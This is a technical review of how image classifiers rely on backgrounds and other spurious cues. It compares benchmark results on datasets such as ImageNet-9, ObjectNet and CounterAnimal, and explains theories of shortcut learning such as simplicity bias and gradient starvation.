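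The two findings are compatible because a logit adds up evidence from the whole picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak network adds 3 points to the correct class because of the object and 4 points to a wrong class because of a misleading background, so it picks the wrong class. A better network might add 9 points to the correct class and 5 to the wrong one. It uses the background more but still gives the right answer.

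Newer networks mostly continue the trend on ImageNet-9. In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) report gaps of 4.7 points for a ResNet-152 and 4.6 for a ViT-B, both trained on ImageNet with modern methods. Two versions of DINOv2, a vision transformer first trained on a large collection of unlabeled images, had gaps of 6.0 and 5.3 points. They conclude that such pretraining doesn't necessarily make a network more robust to backgrounds. But the differences are small. The largest, 1.4 points, corresponds to about 57 of the 4,050 test pictures.

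*LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports larger background gaps for three other recent networks, which had learned from images and captions and were each given a new final layer trained on the original ImageNet-9 photographs. Their accuracy was 6–7 points lower on Mixed-Same than on the originals and 17–19 points lower on Mixed-Rand, so their background gaps were 11–12 points. These gaps are within the range of the ImageNet-trained networks of 2020, but about twice those that Aniraj and colleagues report.

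Li's experiment supports the link between higher accuracy and smaller losses. It used eight kinds of animal and vehicle and eight kinds of background. Li used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest pairing of objects with backgrounds, then tested the other half on new photographs. Among the 14 that passed the pasting check, average accuracy was 50.3% with random pairings and 43.7% with the hardest one. All 14 lost accuracy, and those with the lowest ImageNet accuracy generally lost the most (rank correlation −0.80). Two combinations, airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea, accounted for much of the average loss.

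### Small objects on unfamiliar backgrounds

The trend is less clear in Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, Fatima and colleagues' set of pictures in which resized objects are pasted onto their own or random backgrounds. The table gives accuracy in percent for objects in the centre. "Large" objects fill a quarter of the picture and "small" ones a sixteenth.

| Network | Ordinary photographs | Large, own background | Large, random background | Small, own background | Small, random background |
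|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.9 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 20.2 |
| Hiera-B | 84.5 | 74.1 | 47.3 | 49.5 | 4.6 |
| MViTv2-S | 83.8 | 70.5 | 48.0 | 41.4 | 5.4 |
| CoAtNet | 83.6 | 72.7 | 45.5 | 40.8 | 5.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 72.4 | 55.9 | 45.8 | 11.8 |

ConvNeXt-B, which was also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, did best throughout. ResNet-50 was the least accurate on ordinary photographs but beat the remaining three networks on random backgrounds.

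Changing how a network is trained can raise its accuracy on ordinary photographs while lowering it on random backgrounds. Fatima and colleagues compared an older ResNet-50 with a newer one trained with techniques such as blending pictures together and erasing parts of them. Accuracy on ordinary photographs rose from 76.1% to 80.3%. For large objects in the centre, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.9% on their own background but fell from 46.6% to 45.1% on random ones. For large objects in the corner of a random background, it fell from 46.6% to 36.4%. The newer network is about ten points less accurate than the ResNet-50 in the table on large, centred objects with random backgrounds, although the two are almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how accurate a particular network will be when the background is unusual.

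The pasted pieces are rectangles that include some of the object's old surroundings. Their edges blend in better on the object's own background, which could exaggerate the difference. But when the researchers pasted only the object, cut out along its outline, ResNet-50's loss on large objects grew from 17 to 24 points. The visible rectangle is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although many outlines for thin or small objects were inaccurate. Some answers scored as errors may also correctly name an object in the random background.

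In a harder version, Fatima and colleagues pasted nine dog breeds and a box turtle onto backgrounds from classes that ConvNeXt-B often recognises without the object, such as "snorkel" and "volleyball". Its accuracy on large objects in the centre fell from 83.2% on their own backgrounds to 45.4% on the new ones, and to 17.0% in the corner. Fatima and colleagues had used ConvNeXt-B to help select these classes, but ResNet-50's accuracy also fell sharply, from 79.4% to 35.6% in the centre and 28.6% in the corner.

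### How different the background is

Bersch and colleagues measured whether a background does more harm the less it has to do with the object. They pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 backgrounds, making about 954,000 pictures. For the distance between an object and a background, they used the weights that classifiers store for the object's class i and for the class j of the photograph that supplied the background:

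D(i, j) = 1 − (wᵢ · wⱼ) / (‖wᵢ‖ ‖wⱼ‖)

Here wᵢ is the list of weights for class i, the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of wᵢ as a vector. The distance is small if similar features count as evidence for both classes. Bersch and colleagues put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

All 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew, losing 9 to 19 points between the nearest and farthest backgrounds. The average drop was 14.5 points, or 9.9 after adjusting for the objects' size and position and for how hard each object and background was in general. Differences in colour and brightness at the pasted edges explained almost none of the trend.

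But the result depends on the definition of distance. Accuracy declined similarly when distance was based on the weights of separately trained classifiers, but it first fell and then rose when distance was based on the classes' positions in WordNet. So the finding is about which classes the networks distinguish by similar features, not which are related in the everyday sense. Even with the original measure, accuracy tended to rise with distance on 76 of the 260 backgrounds. These 76 were more often indoor or other human settings than natural ones.

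A network can also detect the object and still give the wrong answer. Bersch and colleagues read out a separate prediction from each patch in the late layers of a vision transformer. For some misclassified images, many patches still predicted the right class. A rule that sometimes promoted the second-ranked class to first, based partly on the location of the patches that predicted it, raised accuracy by 5.7 points. They chose the rule's settings on the same images they used to measure this gain, so the gain on new images could be smaller.

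Strange backgrounds mainly cause object detectors, which locate and name objects, to miss objects. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors on pictures of single objects on new backgrounds and found that missed objects increased by 90–227%, while false detections fell by 33–61%.

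## How do classifiers do on photographs that break ImageNet's patterns?

Pasted and regenerated pictures can contain flaws that cause a classifier to make mistakes. Ordinary photographs avoid this problem but are harder to control. A photograph of a cow on a beach differs from one of a cow in a pasture in background, and usually in light, distance and pose. If a classifier recognises only the cow in the pasture, any of these differences could be the reason.

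In an early example from 2018, Sara Beery and two colleagues at Caltech showed that a commercial recognition service identified cows in alpine pastures but missed or mislabeled cows on beaches. They also trained networks on pictures from camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. A camera trap stays in one place, so its pictures all have nearly the same background. The networks made many more errors at locations that were not in the training set. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) cites this work for a slightly different example, in which a model that has seen camels only on sand and cows only on grass is confused by a cow on sand.

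### New photographs from the old recipe

ImageNetV2 is the test set that differs least from ImageNet's original validation set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built it for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by repeating the procedure behind the original set. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded in about the same years and showed each one to at least ten Mechanical Turk workers, who saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given class. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it. For each class, the researchers picked ten photographs whose selection frequencies matched those of the original validation photographs.

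Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and a ResNet-152 from 78.3% to 67.0%. A straight line fits the results well, with both accuracies in percent:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Chance can't explain the drop, since the margin of error with 10,000 photographs is about one point. Overfitting doesn't explain it either. Researchers had tuned their models on the same validation photographs for years, but the newest models didn't improve only on those. The slope of the line is above 1, so each point gained on the old photographs went with slightly more than a point on the new ones. The remaining explanation is that the two sets of photographs differ in some way.

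Recht and colleagues then built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using photographs that workers had selected more often.

| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original validation set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Highest in the class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets contain correctly labeled photographs from the same website, yet average accuracy differs by up to 14 points among them. The networks did worse on photographs that fewer workers selected. Recht and colleagues didn't establish why, but they suggested object size, photographic filters and unusual poses as possible reasons.

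They also give a simple model of how harder photographs could produce this pattern. Each classifier has a skill s and each photograph a difficulty τ, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If difficulty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

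For example, if σ = 1, two classifiers with skills of 1.2 and 0.5 score 80% and 64% when the mean difficulty is 0, and 69% and 50% when it is 0.5. Both lose accuracy, but the better one stays ahead and loses less, much as on ImageNetV2, even though the calculation involves no spurious feature.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of the extra difficulty to the matching step. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often people in general would select a photograph. The paper compares the problem to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand also gives ten heads and seems to match the rigged coins, but it almost certainly won't match if you flip it ten more times. Similarly, the Flickr pool probably contained more unclear photographs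 than the original validation set, which the ImageNet team had already filtered, so a high score for a photograph from the pool was more likely to be luck.

Engstrom and colleagues showed each photograph to 40 workers and measured its selection frequency, the share of workers who said it matched its label. The average was 85.2% for the original ImageNet photographs and 80.7% for those in ImageNetV2. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. Some of that remainder may come from labels, since photographs with several valid labels appear to be more common in ImageNetV2.

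A smaller drop in accuracy also wouldn't have shown that the classifiers don't use spurious features, because photographs from the same website and similar searches probably show the objects with the same things around them.

### Household objects in unusual positions

To break the usual arrangements of objects in photographs, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (*ObjectNet*, 2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes, with random instructions about how to turn each object, where to put it and which angle to photograph it from. This produced 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. On these shared classes, ImageNet-trained networks from 2012 to 2018 were 40–45 percentage points less accurate than on ImageNet.

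Barbu and colleagues report that unfamiliar backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints each lower accuracy, so the overall drop combines all three effects. A network trained on few photographs of chairs from above may fail to recognise a chair from that angle even if the background doesn't affect its prediction.

Clutter also lowers accuracy on ObjectNet. ImageNet photographs often show a single object close up, while ObjectNet photographs tend to include other things as well. Borji drew a rectangle around the named object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the rectangle. Accuracy was 20–30 points higher than in Borji's own tests on the whole photographs, but only 10–15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for them. Barbu and colleagues' results were higher than Borji's, possibly because they had averaged over several altered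 copies of each picture. For bananas, one network's accuracy rose from 27% to 70%.

Borji's gain from cropping also has several possible causes, because cropping removes most of the background, removes competing objects and makes the named object larger. Even after cropping, classifiers did much worse on these photographs than on ImageNet. Borji also found that many photographs in the set are hard for people to recognise.

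In a related 2019 comparison, Terrance DeVries and colleagues at Facebook tested commercial recognition services on photographs of household goods from homes around the world. The services were less accurate on goods from poorer countries, partly because the goods themselves looked different, as with dish soap, and partly because of context, such as a toothbrush kept somewhere other than a bathroom. Only the toothbrush example involves an object without its usual surroundings. A network that had never seen a certain kind of soap could fail to recognize it without using any background cue.

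### Photographs that one network got wrong

ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 failed on. They have no particular background or viewpoint in common. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) explains that the dataset's creators downloaded many photographs of ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then deleted those that the network classified correctly or for which it gave the correct class a probability above 15%. This left 7,500 photographs. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), they cover 200 classes, and the creators manually removed photographs with several objects, which should reduce the problem of multiple valid labels.

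The errors carried over to other networks. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) reports 10.2% accuracy for a larger ImageNet-trained network. The best network trained first on Instagram pictures reached 61.0%, about 25 points below its accuracy on the validation set.

As with Spurious ImageNet, these low scores don't measure how often a network fails in ordinary use. A network that is right on 90% of 100,000 photographs would score zero on a test made up of the other 10,000. ImageNet-A shows that different networks share many errors, but these may come from misleading backgrounds, odd poses, poor light or confusion between similar animals.

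All of these scores are now out of date. Meta's Perception Encoder, a CLIP-like model from 2025, scores about 88% on ObjectNet and 93% on ImageNet-A. It scores about five percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on the original validation set.

### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

CounterAnimal is meant to isolate the background while using only real photographs. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built it in four steps:

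1. They downloaded the latest 300–800 photographs of each of a selection of ImageNet animals from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife.
2. They removed photographs that were mislabeled, damaged or unclear, or in which the animal was small or largely hidden.
3. They labeled the background of each remaining photograph as snow, grass, water, sky and so on.
4. They ran one CLIP model on the photographs and kept the animals for which its accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the "common" group and the one with the lowest became the "uncommon" group.

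The final set has 45 animals, with 7,174 photographs in the common groups and 5,926 in the uncommon ones. The CLIP model recognised 98% of polar bears on snow and 71% of those on grass. For vultures, its accuracy was 88% against the sky and 42% in trees. For dung beetles, it was 57% on earth and 17% on a person's hand.

The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the models Wang and colleagues tested. All of them chose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The number after the slash is the patch width in pixels. The first row shows the model they used to choose the groups.

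| Model | Training data | Common | Uncommon | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.13 | 36.95 | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's own | 69.13 | 45.62 | 23.51 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's own | 73.08 | 56.56 | 16.52 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's own | 85.38 | 70.28 | 15.10 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | DFN-5B | 88.55 | 79.13 | 9.42 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.84 | 64.36 | 15.48 |
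| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97 | 74.98 | 9.99 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.44 | 66.07 | 15.37 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12 | 81.47 | 7.65 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that CLIP models have learned to rely on these backgrounds and that ImageNet-trained models are more robust to them. Among networks of the same design, the ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 lost 10 points, while the five CLIP versions lost between 14 and 21. But the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which has a different design, lost slightly more than OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

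The comparison also favours the ImageNet networks, because Wang and colleagues chose the groups by looking for a CLIP model's failures. They did this because most earlier tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. The drops therefore can't show which kind of model relies more on backgrounds overall. A set built around a ResNet-50's failures might give the opposite ranking.

### How much of the gap comes from the background?

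Choosing groups by accuracy creates a more basic problem, because anything that lowers a group's accuracy, not just its background, helps it qualify as "uncommon". One of the pairs compares flamingos in water with flamingos against the sky. A flamingo against the sky is usually flying, so its shape also differs. A beetle on a hand is probably also photographed differently from a beetle on the ground.

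In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested how much the background matters by removing it. A segmentation program divided each photograph into separate objects. The researchers selected one object, turned everything outside its outline gray and cropped the picture around it. If backgrounds fully explained the gap between the common and uncommon groups, classifiers should then have done equally well on both.

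For OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the gap shrank from 15.0 to 8.5 points. The gaps for two other CLIP models, about 10 and 6 points, hardly changed. For AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes an outline as an extra input, the gap shrank from 17.0 to 15.2 points. The AlphaCLIP result is weaker evidence because the model still receives the background, with only a hint about where to focus. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the uncommon photographs may simply be harder by 8–10 points.

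The researchers used the correct label to choose the object, taking the region that gave the correct class the highest probability. This could sometimes select background that hints at the class instead of the animal, as it did in 5 of 100 cases on another set of bird pictures. But a rule that doesn't use the label left a gap of 8.8 points for the same ViT-L/14, almost the same as the 8.5 points with the label, so the choice of region probably doesn't explain the remaining gap.

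The cause of the 6.5-point reduction in the gap is less clear. Cropping also enlarges the animal, which could help more in the uncommon photographs if the animals there are smaller. The gray surroundings may also cause errors, as in the ablation experiments. For this model, the background therefore explains at most a moderate part of the gap, perhaps less than 6.5 points.

A drop in accuracy from one group of photographs to another shows that the second group is harder for the classifier, but it does not by itself identify a spurious feature, even when someone has sorted the photographs by background. To attribute the drop to the background, a researcher has to change only the background or show that the two groups are otherwise equally difficult. However, *SwordBench* (2026) still describes the drop on CounterAnimal as showing that CLIP bases its predictions partly on the background.

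### Assigning a cause to each error

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, tried to find the cause of each error separately. They used OpenAI's ViT-B/16 and a new kind of heatmap:

1. They sorted the image patches into groups with similar internal features, so that one group might cover the bird and another the water.
2. They blocked the network from using one group of patches, in every layer, and measured how far the match between the picture and the predicted class name fell. Groups that caused a larger fall received a higher weight in the heatmap.
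3. A segmentation program outlined the foreground. If the heatmap overlapped more with the background than with the foreground, the error counted as background-driven.
4. For the other errors, they gave GPT-4o the correct and predicted class names and asked whether the two would look similar.

If s is the original match and sₖ the match with group k blocked, the weight of the group is

wₖ = (s − sₖ) / Σⱼ (s − sⱼ)

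where the sum runs over all the groups. Blocking patches in every layer makes this method closer to ablation than to Grad-CAM. When the researchers replaced the highest-weighted pixels with noise, CLIP's accuracy fell faster than with seven earlier heatmap methods, so the highlighted regions do matter to the network.

CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the common photographs and 46.6% of the uncommon ones. Agarwal and colleagues attribute 6.23% and 7.26% respectively to the background. They don't say clearly what these are percentages of, but they are probably shares of the errors, because elsewhere in the paper the shares for different causes add up to more than the total error rate. If so, the background caused errors on about 2.0% of the common photographs and 3.4% of the uncommon ones. That 1.4-point difference is only about a tenth of the 14.5-point gap in accuracy. Around 60% of all the errors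 were confusions between similar classes, such as a jaguar labeled "cheetah".

#### What the heatmaps can miss

The heatmap shows which region supported the wrong answer, but not whether a different background would have produced the right one. Suppose, with invented scores, that a polar bear's body adds 8 to "ice bear", ImageNet's name for the class, and 9 to "brown bear", and that snow adds another 2 to "ice bear". On snow, "ice bear" wins by 10 to 9. On grass, "brown bear" wins by 9 to 8, and the heatmap correctly highlights the bear. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between similar species, but the error also comes from relying on the background, because the network would have been right if there had been snow.

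The foreground also includes more than the animal, because the researchers told the segmentation program to include other "foreground objects", such as a bucket next to an animal. If a bird feeder made CLIP answer "hummingbird", the error would therefore probably not count as background-driven. Finally, GPT-4o judged similarity from the names alone, so it could not tell whether the animal in a particular photograph looked like the predicted one.

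### Changing only the background

Agarwal and colleagues also built a test called COVAR, in which only the background is supposed to change. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, including a desert, a living room, a railway track and a cloudy sky. This produced 33,000 pictures.

OpenAI's ViT-B/16 was on average 23.78 points less accurate on photographs that break ImageNet's patterns than on the original photographs, but the drop varied widely by class. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes. It fell by more than 50 points each for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live along streams). In one example, CLIP labeled a barn spider on a beach as a crab. The best of the 18 models tested was right on 65.2% of the pictures, compared with 52.2%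 for ViT-B/16.

The researchers also made copies with other changes, two of which lowered ViT-B/16's accuracy by about the same amount, apparently for different reasons. When they extended the scene so that the object became smaller, accuracy fell to 25.0%, and the share of errors they attributed to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. For example, a small elephant on a railway track was classified as a "freight car". When they showed the object from a new angle, accuracy fell to 26.1%, but the background's share of errors barely changed, at 16.8%. The result for small objects agrees with what Fatima and colleagues found with pasted objects.

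COVAR also allows a check on the method of assigning causes, because the researchers meant to change only the background. With the new backgrounds, ViT-B/16 was wrong on 47.8% of the pictures. If the background drove 15.6% of those errors, it caused errors on only about 7.5% of the pictures, which is less than a third of the 23.78-point drop.

The editing model may have damaged the objects. Agarwal and colleagues compared the edited pictures with the original photographs, not with copies that the model had redrawn on their original backgrounds, so the drop includes any such damage. Alternatively, the heatmaps may miss most of the background's influence, as in the polar bear example. If so, they probably also underestimate its influence on CounterAnimal, and the background accounts for somewhere between a tenth of the gap, as the heatmaps suggest, and all of it, as the original interpretation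 assumed.

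## Why do networks learn what accompanies an object?

People usually photograph dog sleds when dogs are pulling them across snow, and seldom when they are in storage, so an image search for "dogsled" returns mostly pictures of sledding. ImageNet's organisers relied on such searches. The single label "dogsled" doesn't indicate which part of the picture is the sled or mention the huskies and the snow.

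Even camera settings vary with the subject. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) examined about 40 million captioned web pictures that still had their camera data. Pictures of football tended to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differed in exposure time. Photographers have good reasons for these choices, but a network could use each of these regularities as a clue to the label.

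### How much huskies alone can predict

Suppose, with invented numbers, that huskies in snow appear in 90% of dog-sled images, in 2% of the images in each of three northern dog classes, and in 0.01% of the images in each of the other 996 classes. If all the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

P(dog sled | huskies in snow) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 3 × 0.02 + 996 × 0.0001) = 0.9 / 1.0596 ≈ 0.85

The table shows the same calculation as numbers of photographs, with 1,300 per class.

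| Classes | Photographs with huskies in snow | Share of all such photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Dog sled | 1,170 | 85% |
| Three northern dogs | 78 | 6% |
| The other 996 | about 129 | 9% |

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1,000, or 6.91, on every photograph. On a dog-sled photograph, the huskies and snow alone can raise the probability of the correct label to 0.85, which reduces the loss to −ln 0.85, or 0.16. Learning to recognise the sled could then reduce the loss by at most another 0.16, just over 2% of the original loss.

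A network has more to gain from learning to recognise the sled because 130 of the dog-sled photographs do not show huskies in snow. A network that used only huskies in snow would give "dogsled" a probability of about 0.01% on these photographs, a loss of 9.2 on each. Together they would account for 86% of its remaining loss on the class. But it could also reduce this loss by learning another cue, such as harnesses, or by memorising the 130 photographs.

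Huskies are a weaker cue for a dog sled if they often appear without one in the training set. If huskies in snow appeared in 30% of the images in each northern dog class, the probability of a dog sled would fall to 47%. Detecting the sled could then reduce the loss on a photograph with huskies by 0.75, up from 0.16.

The network's answer doesn't adjust if huskies without sleds become common only after training. Suppose 5% of the photographs from a winter kennel show a dog sled, and huskies in snow appear in 90% of these and 60% of the rest. Only 7% of the photographs with huskies in snow would then show a sled, but a network that learned the cue from ImageNet would still give "dogsled" a probability of 85%.

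### Simplicity bias

The Bayes example shows what a network can gain from the huskies, but not why it would learn them before the sled. One explanation is simplicity bias, which Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) describe as the tendency of standard training to find simple models. In their paper, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, a feature is simpler if the boundary between the classes needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best possible accuracy.

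One experiment used images made by joining two small pictures. The first class combined a handwritten 0 with a car, and the second a handwritten 1 with a truck. A network trained on the vehicles alone was 95.4% accurate. But four types of network, including ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digits when trained on the joined pictures. Replacing the vehicles at random had no effect on their answers, while replacing the digits reduced their accuracy to chance.

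The digits also allowed slightly higher accuracy than the vehicles, so relying on them did not reduce accuracy. Shah and colleagues then used artificial data in which a simple cue allowed at most 95% accuracy and each of several complex cues allowed 100%. Small networks still relied only on the simple cue and scored 94–95% on new examples. When the researchers removed that cue, the same networks learned the complex ones and scored 100%.

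The bias isn't always so extreme. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the vehicles in the first task. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that spurious features in real photographs are simple. This is plausible for snow, but a husky isn't obviously simpler than a sled.

#### When more data changes the cue

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when a network will switch to a more complex cue. They treat learning as compression. A rule costs L bits to describe, plus an average of D extra bits per training example to correct its predictions. A complex but more accurate rule becomes cheaper overall when the number of examples exceeds

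N* = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

In the dog-sled example, relying on the husky cue leaves an average loss of 1.07 nats across the class, or about 1.5 bits per photograph. If a perfect sled detector took 2,500 more bits to describe than the husky cue (another invented number), it would need about 1,600 dog-sled photographs to make up for the extra bits, but the class has only about 1,300.

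Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits, varying how reliable and how complex the cues were. The predicted switching points correlated at 0.976 with those of trained networks. More data didn't always make the networks more robust. With enough examples, some switched again, from the digit's shape to a large set of small watermarks. These predicted the training labels better than the digits did, but a new environment could have different watermarks.

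### Gradient starvation

Simplicity bias concerns which cue a network learns, and gradient starvation may explain why it then fails to learn others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones.

For each photograph, the training signal that raises the correct class's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. At the start of training, p is about 0.001, so 1 − p is about 0.999. Once the network has learned to recognize a dogsled photograph by its huskies and p has risen to 0.85, 1 − p is only 0.15. The weights that could detect the sled then receive about 15% of the original signal from that photograph.

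Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, give a formal definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and zⱼ* the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

dzⱼ* / d(sᵢ²) < 0

Strengthening feature i makes the trained network respond less to feature j. This has been proven for a simplified network with two features of unequal strength.

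They also trained a ResNet-50 to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, only 0.85% of which showed blond men. The network was 94.6% accurate overall but 40.4% accurate on blond men. They then penalized large logits to keep the network from becoming very confident from one cue, so that other features would keep receiving a training signal. Accuracy on blond men rose to 83.2%, while overall accuracy fell to 91.6%.

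#### A competing explanation

Both runs used the same photographs, so the way the network trained made a difference, but that doesn't establish that starvation was the cause. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue that the proof relies on an assumption that fails in a very simple case where the penalty still works. They also object that simplicity bias describes early training and doesn't explain why a network fails to learn a better feature later.

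In one simple experiment, each example is a list of 300 numbers. One number always equals the label, +1 or −1. Another is ten times as large but matches the label's sign only 90% of the time, and the rest are noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. When the large number had the wrong sign in 90% of new examples, the model was less than 40% accurate.

Puli and colleagues explain this using the margin, which measures how far an example's score lies on the correct side of the boundary. Ordinary training tends towards the rule that gives every example at least a fixed margin with the smallest weights. Adding 1 to the score takes a weight of 0.1 on a number of size 10, but a weight of 1 on a number of size 1. Relying on the large, unreliable number and using the noise to memorise the exceptions can therefore take smaller weights than relying on the reliable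 number.

They tried four losses that push all the margins towards the same value, including Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty. One test was Waterbirds, in which a network must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most birds appear against the matching background of water or land. The four losses raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 70.8% with ordinary training to 75.9–80.5%.

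On the hair-colour task, ordinary training gave 72.8% accuracy on the worst group, far above the 40.4% in the earlier study by Pezeshki and colleagues. Puli and colleagues found that changing the learning rate and weight decay, two routine training settings, could alter this accuracy by more than 20 points. Part of the improvement reported in the earlier study may therefore be due to a poorly tuned baseline.

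### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is how often the cue alone indicates the correct label. Availability covers whatever makes a network use the cue more than its predictivity justifies, such as the cue's size in the picture.

One experiment trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape helped predict the label. When both colours were 90% predictive, the network relied more on the circle as its size relative to the square increased. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle even if its colour was less predictive.

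For a simplified two-layer network, Hermann and colleagues derive a rule for which cue has more influence. Let a be a cue's availability and ρ its predictivity, and define μ by ρ = Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The network is more sensitive to cue 1 than to cue 2 if

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

A cue that is 90% predictive has a μ of 1.28, and one that is 85% predictive has a μ of 1.04. By this rule, the less predictive cue has more influence once it is about 1.24 times as available as the other. The derivation uses several approximations, so the exact threshold may not apply to real networks. A purely linear network shows no such bias.

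How easily a network can detect a feature, or the feature's availability, also affects what it learns from photographs. On Waterbirds, making the bird larger, removing parts of the background or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on birds with the wrong background. This fits classifiers' strong reliance on context in Hard ImageNet, where many objects are small. In practice, though, availability is hard to separate from predictiveness. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rises as it becomes more predictive.

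### Frequency shortcuts in networks trained on ImageNet

Most of these experiments used artificial data or only two classes. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for easy cues used by networks trained on all of ImageNet-1k. They used the Fourier transform, which splits a picture into wave patterns ranging from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). A frequency shortcut is a small set of these frequencies that is enough for a network to recognise a class.

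For each class, researchers tested random sets of frequencies and kept those that gave the network the lowest loss. Six rounds of this narrowed the set to about 5% of all frequencies. They then removed all other frequencies from the test photographs. ResNet-18 recognised 66% of window screens in the intact photographs and 94% in the filtered ones. "Window screen" was the only class above 90%. In a separate test with ten classes, a ResNet-18 recognised 98% of Siamese cats and 90% of oxen from filtered pictures, but only 26% of golden retrievers.

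These percentages include only pictures of the class itself, so they don't show whether the same filter would also make other things look like window screens. Most of the shortcuts also correspond to textures, and textures such as a screen's mesh or a cat's fur are part of the object. The study therefore shows that ImageNet networks use simple cues, but provides little evidence about accompanying objects.

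Learning simple cues doesn't always stop a network from learning others. A transformer called CCT had the most frequency shortcuts of the networks tested. It was about as accurate as ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs, but scored higher on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones (57.7% versus 48.9%).

The evidence that cues compete is clearer on texture datasets. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks learned from a few low frequencies even though the high frequencies predicted the label better. The networks could learn the high frequencies once the low ones were removed. The order of learning also matters. In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026), networks first learned to use the strength of each wave pattern and only later their alignment.

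### Can early training prevent a shortcut?

If networks learn simple cues first, making those cues unreliable at the start of training might keep the networks from relying on them later. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. Early cue precision is the probability that a simple cue matches the label early in training.

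Researchers laid faint textures over photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and varied how often the texture matched the object during early training. They then trained the networks further on pictures whose textures were a strong cue to the class. The test pictures combined an object from one class with a texture from another. The table shows how often the networks named the object's class and how often they named the texture's class, in percent, averaged over a ResNet-18 and a smaller network.

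| Early match between texture and label | Object, after early training | Texture, after early training | Object, one epoch later | Texture, one epoch later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5 | 6.8 | 4.7 | 82.7 |
| 75% | 8.8 | 74.7 | 0.2 | 99.4 |
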